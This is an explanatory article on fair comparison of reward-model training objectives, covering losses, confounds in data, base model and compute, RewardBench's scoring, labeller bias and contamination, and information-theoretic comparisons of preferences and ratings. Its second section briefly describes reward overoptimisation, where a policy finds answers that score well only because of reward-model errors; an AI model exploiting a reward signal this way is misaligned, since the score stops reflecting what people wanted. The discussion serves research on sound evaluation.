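# Comparing reward-model training objectives fairly: how studies match data, compute and sample size

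## What a reward-model comparison has to hold equal

A reward model scores or ranks the outputs of another model. Developers of language models need one because no formula measures whether an answer is helpful, and people cannot grade every answer a model produces in training. They collect a limited number of human judgements, train the reward model to predict them, and then use its scores instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI first trained a language model to imitate answers written by hired labellers. Labellers then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

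The policy is the model that produces the outputs, and a reward model can improve those outputs in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Both methods search for high scores, and a hard enough search finds answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward as the policy drifted from its starting model. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, add a further use, selecting data for fine-tuning.

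Many papers claim that one way of training a reward model beats another. Each claim rests on a comparison between arms. An arm is one method together with the labels, base model, computing time and tuning the experimenters gave it. Arms often differ in several of these at once, so the better score has several possible causes.

### Losses and types of reward model

The training objective is the loss a reward model minimises, along with the label format that loss needs. A preference dataset usually contains prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it can also contain rankings, numerical ratings or written critiques.

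For preferences the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from a model of paired comparisons in which every item has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, with $r$ the score, turns that probability into $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the labeller's actual choice:

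$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. Bradley-Terry scores therefore have no natural zero. Before starting reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the example answers written by labellers had an average score of zero.

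A regression reward model learns to predict the numerical rating of a single response, for instance its helpfulness on a five-point scale. The usual loss is the squared error, with $s$ the rating:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2$$

A prediction of 3.5 for a response rated 3 has a squared error of 0.25, regardless of the other responses to the prompt. The scores take their zero and unit from the rating scale. A preference can also be missing from the ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a labeller may give two responses a 3 and still like one of them better.

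Problems with a checkable answer allow other labels. An outcome reward model trains on one label for a whole solution, correct or incorrect, and outputs a probability $p$ that the solution is correct. Its loss is $-\log p$ for a correct solution and $-\log(1-p)$ for an incorrect one. In the version that Lambert treats as canonical, the model makes this prediction at every token (a word or piece of a word), and the label is the same at each one. Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer is therefore labelled correct throughout. A process reward model trains on one label per step, so ten for a ten-step solution, and sums the same loss over the steps.

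Scalar and generative reward models differ in the form of their output. A scalar reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number after a single forward pass through the network. A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, either immediately or after some reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides generative models into probability-based ones, which use the probabilities of the possible verdict tokens, and critique-based ones, which write out their reasons.

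Label format and output form can vary independently. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained generative models on three label formats: a yes or no on the final answer, a verdict on each step, and a verdict on each step preceded by a written rationale. The method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a generative model judge every step but rewards only its verdict on the final outcome, so it produces step scores without step labels. According to Lambert, a scalar model trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution is still a Bradley-Terry model, not an outcome reward model. A reported win for "generative over scalar" or "process over outcome" can therefore reflect changes in both label format and output form, so the reader has to check which labels each arm received.

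### Confounds and gold reward models

A confound is a difference between arms, other than the one under study, that could produce the observed result. Suppose a team trains one reward model with a new loss on 20,000 labelled pairs and another with the Bradley-Terry loss on 10,000 pairs. The model trained with the new loss agrees more often with the labels in a held-out test set. Either the new loss or the extra 10,000 labels could explain the improvement, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

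Extra labels can matter more than extra optimiser steps. In a check on their own results, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that four passes over the same labels did no better than one, while one pass over four times as many labels did substantially better with the same number of steps as the four passes. A comparison that matches steps exactly can therefore still be confounded by a difference in the number of labels.

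Gao and colleagues could afford such checks because they did not pay people for the labels. They used a gold reward model, a fixed model that stands in for human judgement, with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. A gold model can also grade whatever a policy writes after training. Static accuracy, which is how often a reward model agrees with the labels of a fixed test set, does not cover these new outputs.

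The weak point is the gold model's accuracy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator on pairs of stories labeled by Reddit votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but they caution that this does not establish agreement with people about the stories that policies later write. A gold model can also resemble one arm of the comparison more than the other. Theirs gives its verdict without reasoning, as does one of the two kinds of judge they compare. It is hard to tell from the experiment itself whether this similarity biases the result.

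### Two questions that need different matching

How much a comparison should hold equal depends on its purpose. One purpose is to measure the effect of the training objective when all else is equal. Another is to find which complete pipeline, from labelling to finished reward model, is better for a given budget.

Medical statisticians have long made the same distinction, between *explanatory* trials, which test a causal hypothesis, and *pragmatic* trials, which inform a choice between options. *Making trials matter* takes these terms from the statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* (Muthumaraswamy, Baggott and colleagues, 2025) retells their example of a drug that patients take for 30 days to make a cancer more sensitive to radiotherapy. Testing whether the drug works requires a control group that also waits 30 days before radiotherapy.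 Testing whether it is worth prescribing requires one that starts radiotherapy at once, as it would in any hospital, so neither trial could use the other's control group.

A study that compares reward-model objectives needs the same prompts, responses and base model in both arms, and labels that differ only as far as the losses require. The best argument for this design is that other laboratories can apply what it shows about a loss to their own labels and base models, and the finding still holds if the price of annotation or computing changes. A fall in the price of labels can, however, reverse the result of a pipeline comparison.

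To answer the pipeline question, a study should give each arm the same budget and spend it as that arm's advocates would, for example on more of the cheaper labels or on a larger base model. The strongest argument for this comparison is that nobody deploys a loss by itself. Strict equality can also handicap an arm by imposing labels or settings that no competent user would choose, much as the waiting control group receives worse care than real patients do. Someone with a budget and a deadline needs to know which pipeline works better, even if the comparison doesn't show why.

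Real studies fall between these extremes. Wang and colleagues require identical prompts and responses and high-quality labels, which suits a comparison of objectives. But they also require labellers to produce each kind of label for its own purpose, because Bradley-Terry models trained poorly on preferences they had computed from ratings. So even a careful test of two losses may have to use different labels for each, in which case it measures the combined effect of the loss and its label format.

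Raychev and colleagues come closer to comparing whole pipelines, as they acknowledge. They train the judges that answer directly by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the correct verdicts. They train the judges that reason first with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several attempts at each example and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A gap between the two could therefore come from the reasoning or from the training method. The comparison is a sound test of the two recipes, but it doesn't isolate what reasoning adds.

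### The quantities that can be matched

Seven quantities recur in these comparisons, and a paper that claims "equal budgets" may have equalised any one of them.

- Prompts and responses. If one arm learns from easier prompts, or from responses by stronger models, the texts themselves may decide the result.
- The number of judgements. A judgement is one act of labelling by one person, so five people who compare the same pair make five judgements on one item. The extra four reduce noise without adding any new text.
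- Annotation cost, in time or money. Checking ten steps of a proof takes longer than checking its last line. Automatic labels have a cost too: Zhong and colleagues describe methods that label a step by sampling many continuations from it and counting how often they reach the right answer, which replaces wages with computing time.
- The base model and its parameter count. Together these approximate capacity, meaning what a model is able to represent and learn. They do not fix its cost. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, give the case of a network that reuses the same weights in many layers: it has few parameters and still has to compute every layer.
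- Optimiser steps and training compute. A step is one update of the weights. Dehghani and colleagues regard a step count as meaningless by itself, since a designer can pack more work into each step. Compute, which researchers usually count in floating-point operations, is the sturdier measure.
- Scoring compute, the cost of using the finished model. A scalar model needs one forward pass per response, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes as considerably cheaper than generating text. During reinforcement learning the reward model runs on every answer that the policy samples, so a small difference per answer adds up.
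- Tuning effort, or how many settings the experimenters tried for each arm. One shared learning rate looks even-handed and may suit only one loss. Wang and colleagues searched separately for each arm, and the rates they settled on differ by up to a factor of three.

Tuning also matters when papers claim that a new method does almost as well as an old one with a fraction of the training. Dehghani and colleagues reject such claims if the old method wasn't tuned to train efficiently. They show that an image classifier learned much faster on a short training schedule than on a long one but finished at a lower accuracy, so the same method can look efficient or accurate depending on what it is tuned for.

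### Why matching one quantity unmatches another

A study can match preference and rating data by number of responses, number of judgements or labelling time, and the choice could change which training objective wins. A labeller who compares two responses to one prompt produces one preference, while a labeller who rates them produces two ratings. Suppose, for illustration, that a comparison takes 2 minutes and a rating takes 1.5, and that the rating arm has 400 ratings of 200 pairs, which take 600 minutes. Matching the responses gives the preference arm 200 preferences and 400 minutes of labelling. Matching the number of judgements gives it 400 preferences, which require 800 minutes and twice as many responses as the rating arm. Matching the time gives it 300 preferences on 300 pairs.

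The mismatch in label counts also changes the number of optimiser steps. The same 400 responses yield 200 preferences or 400 ratings, so at 20 labels per batch, one pass over the data takes 10 steps for preferences and 20 for ratings. The experimenter can double the batch size for ratings to equalise the steps, but batch size affects the best learning rate, which then has to be retuned.

Rankings widen the gap between the number of comparisons and the number of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons from one prompt, one labelling task and nine forward passes. When they shuffled these comparisons into the dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because comparisons from one ranking are highly correlated. Putting all the comparisons from a prompt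 into one batch element stopped the overfitting and saved computation. Thirty-six comparisons from one ranking clearly carry less information than 36 from separate prompts, so a study arm with more comparisons may still have less information to train on.

With generative reward models, training on the same number of labels can take very different amounts of compute. In most such training only the final verdict has a label, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) observes, so the written reasoning uses compute but no annotation. In the setup of Raychev and colleagues, for example, both arms see every labelled pair in both orders. A supervised fine-tuning step uses 128 of these ordered examples, while a GRPO sampling round draws 8 attempts at each of 16. Both process 128 sequences, but the GRPO arm covers an eighth as many labelled examples and has to generate 128 chains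 of reasoning first. Matching the labelled examples would take eight times as many GRPO rounds, while matching the compute would leave the GRPO arm with far fewer labels.

An experimenter has to choose the quantity that fits the question, hold it equal, and report the others. The table gives the usual consumption per item, meaning one training example in the format the reward model needs.

| Reward model | One item | Labels per item | Computation to score |
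|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry loss | A prompt and two responses | One preference | One forward pass per response |
| Scalar, regression loss | A prompt and one response | One rating for each quality rated | One forward pass per response |
| Scalar, outcome labels | A problem and one solution | One label, correct or incorrect | One forward pass per solution |
| Scalar, process labels | A problem and one solution in K steps | K step labels | One forward pass in the basic form, more in some methods |
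| Generative, verdict only | A prompt and, usually, two responses | One preference | Reading both responses and writing a few tokens, often in both orders |
| Generative, with reasoning | A prompt and, usually, two responses | One preference, and none for the reasoning | The same reading, plus writing the whole chain of reasoning token by token |

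## What leaderboards of published reward models can show

A leaderboard scores finished reward models on the same test, but their developers choose the labels, base model and training budget. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched the first leaderboard for reward models, RewardBench, in 2024. Developers often cite their rank on it as evidence that a reward model is good. A higher rank alone doesn't show that a model's training objective is better, because differences in labels, base model or training budget could also explain it.

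### How RewardBench scores a model

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, assembled 2,985 test items, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The reward model scores the two responses separately and wins the item if the chosen response gets the higher score, so random guessing earns 50%. The items fall into four categories:

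- Chat (358 items) pairs a good answer to an everyday request with a worse one, usually from a weaker model.
- Chat-Hard (456 items) has closer pairs and trick questions, such as a rejected response that reads well but answers a slightly different prompt.
- Safety (740 items) tests for a preference for refusing dangerous requests, and for answering harmless ones that contain alarming words.
- Reasoning (1,431 items) sets correct code against buggy code and correct maths solutions against faulty ones.

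The overall score is the mean of the four category scores, although the original paper also added some older test sets at half weight. Within Reasoning, the 447 maths items together count as much as the 984 coding items. Each Chat item judged correctly adds 0.07 points to the overall score and each coding item adds 0.013, so an objective that fixes ten chat errors gains over five times as much as one that fixes ten coding errors.

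Small gaps between reward models' leaderboard scores are weak evidence that one model is better than another. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a strong reward model scored 76.4%, 77.1% or 77.6% on the same 985 prompts from another dataset, depending only on how many examples it processed at once. The post estimates that most results of this kind have an unavoidable error of 1–3%. In October 2024, the top two models on RewardBench were 0.3 points apart.

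### Data, base model and objective vary together

A leaderboard ranking is observational evidence, like a comparison of patients who chose their own treatment, because each developer chooses the loss, base model and data together. According to Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement, the leader at launch was a 34-billion-parameter model trained from Yi-Chat with a loss over several ranked responses at once. The runner-up was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model and yields an implicit reward from the change in each response's probability. The two models differ in loss, base model and size, so their order can't be attributed to any one of these.

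The top models of October 2024 were just as hard to compare. Nvidia's model, from Wang and colleagues, scored 94.1. It started from Llama 3.1 70B and learned from human ratings with a regression loss, then from human preferences with a variant of the Bradley-Terry loss. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024) trained it with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on about 82,000 preference pairs. About 73% of those pairs got their labels from the scores of ArmoRM, a regression reward model that was also on the leaderboard, so Skywork's result isn't purely a success for Bradley-Terry training.

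Changing the data alone can change the score by more than most changes of loss. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B with the Bradley-Terry loss on an older collection of 700,000 pairs, following that collection's training recipe, and it scored 88.1, against 93.8 when trained on their own much smaller set. When they kept their data and base model fixed and tried eight losses, seven scored within 1.5 points of each other. A three-point gap between two leaderboard entries that differ in both data and loss is therefore almost no evidence about the loss.

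The choice of base model affects scores by a similar amount. Wang and colleagues list two earlier Nvidia regression models, which scored 88.8 with Llama 3 70B as the base and 92.0 with the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4. Their own regression model, which predicts the same five qualities, scored 92.4 with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. A paper that introduced a useless loss while moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 could have reported a gain of three points or more. A better loss could also look like a failure if it were tried on an older base model.

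Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, found that about half of the top 30 RewardBench entries in December 2024 used a Llama 3 model as their base. Readers can compare these entries with one another, but the Llama 3 family spans several versions and sizes, the training data still differ, and the results may hold only for Llama 3. The count also does not show that Llama 3 is the best base. If half of all submissions used it, it would fill about half of the top 30 without any advantage. When Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models on 40 base models, some others did better than Llama 3 models of a similar size.

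### GPT-4 labels in Chat-Hard

Nvidia's model scored higher than Skywork's in three of the four categories but lower on Chat-Hard, 85.7 to 91.4. Wang and colleagues found that people had labelled three of Chat-Hard's six subsets and GPT-4 had labelled the other three. Skywork's training data include OffsetBias, a dataset of about 8,500 pairs that GPT-4 had also labelled. A reward model that learns GPT-4's preferences in training will do well on a test that GPT-4 labelled, whether or not people share those preferences.

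On the human-labelled subsets the gap was at most 2.2 points, while on the GPT-4-labelled ones it ranged from 10.8 to 19.2. Multiplying each accuracy by the size of its subset gives the number of items each model got right:

| Subset | Labels from | Items | Nvidia correct | Skywork correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Natural | People | 100 | 95 | 96 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | People | 134 | 119 | 120 |
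| LLMBar Manual | People | 46 | 35 | 36 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | GPT-4 | 92 | 80 | 90 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | GPT-4 | 47 | 34 | 43 |
| MT-Bench Hard | GPT-4 | 37 | 28 | 32 |

Skywork leads by 26 items, 23 of which have GPT-4 labels. Those 23 items account for about 1.3 points of the overall RewardBench score, four times the gap between the two models on that score.

Wang and colleagues offer the shared labeller as one possible explanation, and note that the LLMBar and MT-Bench papers had reported the same tendency to favour models trained on GPT-4 data. Alternatively, training on OffsetBias might teach a reward model to detect the kind of flaw that Chat-Hard tests for, because the dataset's rejected responses look well formed but contain specific errors. However, the human-labelled Neighbor and Manual subsets also test for such flaws, and Skywork gained only one item on each.

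Familiarity with GPT-4's writing is harder to rule out. GPT-4 labelled GPTInst and GPTOut and helped write their prompts or responses, and it wrote some of the responses in OffsetBias. GPT-4-style labels are not enough by themselves to do well on Chat-Hard. Gemma 2 27B scored only 71.7 on it after training on the older 700,000-pair collection, although Liu and colleagues report that more than half of that collection's labels came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Having people relabel the 176 GPT-4 items would show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

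### Training prompts that overlap with the test

Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's first author, announced in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* that some of the top models had trained on data that overlapped with the benchmark. The overlap came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset that Skywork had included in its preference data. Magpie Ultra's makers gave Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and had it generate the user's message. The RewardBench team suspected that the test prompts were in Llama's training data and that the model was reproducing them. If so, developers could contaminate their data without using the benchmark directly.

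Liu and colleagues ran Ai2's detection script, which looks for shared sequences of seven to thirteen words or word pieces, on three datasets. It found 15,349 matching prompts in the 700,000-pair collection, 5,402 in Skywork's own set and 2,394 in Nectar. Many open reward models on the leaderboard had been trained on these datasets. Ai2 has since added a contamination note and a list of affected models to its *reward-bench* code.

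Liu and colleagues deleted the overlapping prompts from Magpie Ultra, which left about 77,000 pairs, and retrained the Skywork models with the same hyperparameters. The overall score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27-billion one, whereas both should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them. The larger model's Chat-Hard score did fall, from 91.4 to 89.9. They suggest that the deleted pairs may have carried preferences that conflict with RewardBench's. That is plausible, because a training pair can share a test item's prompt but have different responses and a different kind of preferred response. The retraining also used early stopping based on a small validation set, so the cleaning was not the only change between the two versions.

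Liu and colleagues also report that a version with further filtering and some added data scored 96.8. They did not release it, partly because they couldn't tell whether the score reflected a better reward signal or overfitting to the benchmark.

### What RewardBench 2 changed

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. Each prompt now has one correct response and three wrong ones, except in a small domain called Ties, where several answers are equally correct and the reward model should not strongly favour one of them. The other domains are factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety and focus (staying on the subject of the request), and all six count equally.

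Leading models lost about 20 points. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model fell from 93.8 to 75.8, and ArmoRM fell from 90.8 to 66.5. Much of the drop could come from the format, which requires a model to beat three wrong answers instead of one. A reward model that beats any single wrong answer 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The size of the drop is therefore not a measure of contamination or overfitting.

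Changes in the order of models are more revealing. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own, which they take as a sign that developers may have tuned to the first version. Results in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also suggest this. Models trained on three Magpie datasets scored 87.4 to 87.8 on RewardBench, ahead of the 84.2 for a model trained on one of Ai2's preference mixtures. On RewardBench 2, the model trained on the mixture scored 66.7, while the Magpie models scored at most 60.2.

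Skywork's models trained on cleaned data score slightly lower on the new test than the originals, 75.3 against 75.8 for the larger model and 71.7 against 73.1 for the smaller. The gains that followed the cleaning therefore did not carry over to new prompts.

RewardBench 2 takes its labels from more varied sources, including programs that check whether instructions were followed and hand-checked maths, but it still uses GPT-4o as one of two judges for factuality and as the judge for safety. One of the training sets that Malik and colleagues tested, the Tulu mixture, consists of 270,000 preferences from GPT-4o. Models trained on it do better at factuality than models trained on Skywork's data, possibly because GPT-4o helped to label both the training set and the benchmark. However, the Skywork models do better on safety, where GPT-4o is also the judge, so the evidence is mixed.

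In mid-2025 the top five models on Ai2's leaderboard were Gemini 2.5 Flash at 77.2, two scalar models built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, Claude Opus 4, and Ai2's own 70-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model at 76.1. Gemini and Claude are general-purpose chatbots asked to act as judges, so generative and scalar models scored within about one point of each other at the top. In July 2025 Zhilin Wang, the first author of Nvidia's paper, wrote in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that an 8-billion-parameter model from the second Skywork project beat every rival on each benchmark that its makers tried. The Skywork paper is about curating preference data.

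### Controlled training runs from the RewardBench 2 team

Malik and colleagues did not rely on the leaderboard alone. They trained 120 reward models, varying the base model, the training data, the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes over the data). All 120 used the Bradley-Terry loss, so the runs measure how much the other ingredients matter and leave the objective untested. The table shows the best RewardBench 2 score for three base models of similar size:

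| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

With the Tulu data alone, Llama beats Qwen by nearly six points, but with both datasets Qwen is slightly ahead. The effect of the base model depends on the data, so a leaderboard can't be corrected by subtracting a fixed bonus for each base model. Small differences in the table are not reliable, because the scores are the best from each set of runs and most of the tuning went into the Tulu base. A lack of tuning is unlikely to explain the Tulu base's low scores.

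How a base model was trained before reward training also matters. With both datasets, the plain Llama 3.1 8B model reached 64.9, eight points below the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions. The number of epochs can matter too. Among the best models for each of the 18 combinations of base model and data, 8 had trained for two epochs, although the usual practice is to stop after one to avoid overfitting. A comparison that gives every arm one epoch may therefore stop some of them short of their best.

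The team also found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model or its relatives higher than other reward models did. The test used 977 prompts with answers from eight language models. A test set with many Llama responses could therefore raise or lower the scores of Llama-based reward models, depending on whether those responses are the correct ones.

The match between reward model and policy mattered even more in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Well-matched reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to roughly 60. Reward models based on Llama Instruct did markedly worse despite high benchmark scores. So did those trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differed from the policy's training prompts. Malik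 and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top model's training recipe to their own base model rather than download the top model itself.

### How common each confound is

These cases show how large a confound can be, but they are little evidence of how often it occurs. To estimate that, one would need to sample published comparisons and record whether the arms of each shared their prompts, labels, base model and tuning effort.

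The available counts come from narrow samples. Liu and colleagues found contamination in all three datasets they report checking, but they chose those datasets because they were popular or their own. The Llama 3 share covers only the winners on one leaderboard at one date, and the GPT-4 analysis covers two models on 456 items. For data mismatch, the best evidence is a remark by Wang and colleagues, who knew of no public dataset before theirs with suitable labels for both Bradley-Terry and regression training on the same responses. If they are right, earlier comparisons of the two on public data had to use different responses or converted labels. That makes mismatched data a strong candidate for the most common confound in comparisons of these two objectives, but it doesn't show how common the problem is in the literature as a whole.

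## What theory predicts when sample sizes are equal

Theoretical comparisons avoid a leaderboard's confounds by assuming that both datasets label the same kind of responses, that the way labellers err is known, and that only the type of label differs. One can then calculate how much each label reveals about the responses' scores. Under these assumptions, 10,000 preferences and 10,000 ratings rarely provide the same amount of information about those scores.

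### One comparison against two ratings

Suppose the true scores of two responses differ by $\Delta$, and a labeller prefers the first with probability $p = \sigma(\Delta)$, as the Bradley-Terry loss assumes. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity such as $\Delta$. It adds up over independent observations, and with many of them the variance of the best estimate is about one divided by the total. To calculate it, take the derivative of the label's log-probability with respect to $\Delta$. This is $1-p$ if the first response wins and $-p$ if it loses, and the variance of that derivative is the information:

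$$I_{\text{comparison}} = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The information is highest, at 1/4, when the responses are evenly matched. If the first response wins 90% of the time, the information falls to 0.09 because the outcome is mostly predictable.

Suppose the labeller instead rates both responses, and each rating equals the true score plus independent normal noise with variance $s^2$. The difference between the two ratings has variance $2s^2$, so the ratings carry information $1/(2s^2)$ about $\Delta$. For evenly matched responses, they carry as much information as one comparison when $s^2 = 2$, more when $s^2$ is lower, and as much as two comparisons when $s^2 = 1$.

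The noise here is measured in units of the score, where a one-unit gap means that labellers prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. A rating scale has its own unit. If labellers prefer the better response 88% of the time when two responses differ by one rating point, then a rating point equals two units of score, and the break-even noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7 rating points.

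Prices move the break-even. If a comparison costs $c_c$ and a rating $c_r$, equal information per unit of cost requires

$$s^2 = \frac{c_c}{4\,c_r\,p(1-p)}$$

For evenly matched responses, the break-even variance is the time a comparison takes divided by the time a rating takes. The table gives the break-even variance for three such time ratios. The middle one uses the earlier example of 2 minutes per comparison and 1.5 per rating. Ratings are the better choice when their noise variance is below the value shown.

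| Chance that the better response wins | Comparison costs 2 ratings | Comparison costs 1.33 ratings | Comparison costs 1 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 73% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 5.6 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

The first column also shows the result of matching the number of responses, and the last column shows the result of matching the number of judgements. With evenly matched responses and a noise variance of 1.5, ratings do better if the study matches the number of responses, and comparisons do better if it matches the number of judgements or time.

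The calculation slightly understates the value of ratings. Two ratings also carry information about the average quality of the two responses, which cancels out in a comparison. A reward model can learn from that average if labellers use the scale the same way on every prompt.

### How noisy people's ratings are

Anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher, and processing data cannot add information. This might suggest that ratings are never less informative than comparisons. The logistic model seems consistent with this, because its noise in the difference has a variance of about 3.3, or 1.6 per response, which is below the break-even of 2. A labeller who compared responses by forming a noisy impression of each would therefore give more information by writing both impressions down.

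Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether people compare items by silently rating each one first. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task, each randomly assigned to give numbers or compare pairs. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. Converted ratings had more errors than direct comparisons in all seven tasks. For distances between American cities, the error rate was 46% for converted ratings and 17% for direct comparisons. The gap was only 31% to 29% for the originality, clarity and relevance of product taglines, where "error" meant disagreement between people because there was no true answer. People evidently do not compare by rating first, so the argument from data processing fails.

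Comparing was also quicker, taking 27% to 73% as long as rating. If each item appeared in one pair, those times would lower the break-even variance for evenly matched items from 2 to between 0.5 and 1.5.

Shah and colleagues then asked which method gives the smaller error when each has $n$ judgements to estimate the scores of $d$ items. They assumed normal noise, with variance $\sigma_c^2$ in each rating and $\sigma_o^2$ in the difference behind each comparison. They also assumed that $\sigma_o$ and a limit $B$ on the size of the scores are known, that $n$ is large, and that every pair is compared equally often. Their measure is the minimax risk, the expected squared error of the best estimator in the worst case. Per item, it is

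$$\text{ratings: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

where $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o))$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both errors shrink in proportion to $d/n$, so the better method depends on the noise and not on the number of items or judgements. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, extended this to a wider class of models that includes Bradley-Terry.

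The constants in the bounds are too loose to decide real cases. Since $\kappa$ is never more than 1/4, the bounds guarantee that comparisons do better only if a rating's noise variance is at least 80 times a comparison's. They guarantee that ratings do better only if a rating's noise variance is less than 0.0002 times a comparison's. The bounds don't determine which does better between those ratios, so the paper recommends collecting a few labels of each kind on items with known answers and measuring the noise.

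The researchers also estimated scores from the labels of five random workers at a time, for the three tasks that allowed it. For city distances, comparisons had about half the squared error of ratings (0.17 versus 0.33). For counting spelling mistakes, the errors were nearly equal (0.36 versus 0.35), but comparisons ordered the items better, with a rank correlation of 0.28 versus 0.13. The choice of metric can therefore determine which kind of label looks better.

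It is unclear how far these noise levels apply to reward modelling, because workers earned 20 cents per task and most tasks had a correct numerical answer. Datasets with both kinds of label on the same responses, such as HelpSteer2-Preference, are a better guide.

### Why a ranking of nine is not 36 comparisons

The calculations so far assume that comparisons are independent, but pairs taken from the same ranking are not. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine yields 36, but the eight pairs of neighbouring responses determine the other 28.

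The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, allows a more exact count. In this model the labeller picks the best response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then picks the best of the remainder in the same way, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{l=j}^{K} e^{r_l}}$$

When all the responses are equally good, picking the best of $m$ provides information of $1 - 1/m$, summed over the individual scores. A single pair therefore provides 1/2. Ranking four responses amounts to picking the best of four, then of the remaining three, then of the remaining two, so it provides 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 ≈ 1.92, as much as about 3.8 independent pairs.

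| | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the ranking | 6 | 36 |
| Equivalent independent pairs, using the ranking's own likelihood | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Equivalent independent pairs, after splitting it into pairs | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Separate pairs that the same responses could form, each used once | 2 | 4.5 |

If a study gives one arm 36,000 separate pairs and the other 36,000 pairs from 1,000 rankings of nine responses, the first arm gets about three times as much information. If the study instead matches the number of responses, the ranking arm gets more than twice as much as the other. Both figures depend on the optimistic assumption that labellers rank nine responses as carefully as they compare two.

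Ouyang and colleagues kept the pairs from each ranking together in training and divided the sum of the pairs' losses by K(K−1)/2, the number of pairs in a ranking of K responses. This stops long rankings from dominating, but it gives a ranking of nine the same weight as a ranking of four, although the ranking of nine carries about three times as much information.

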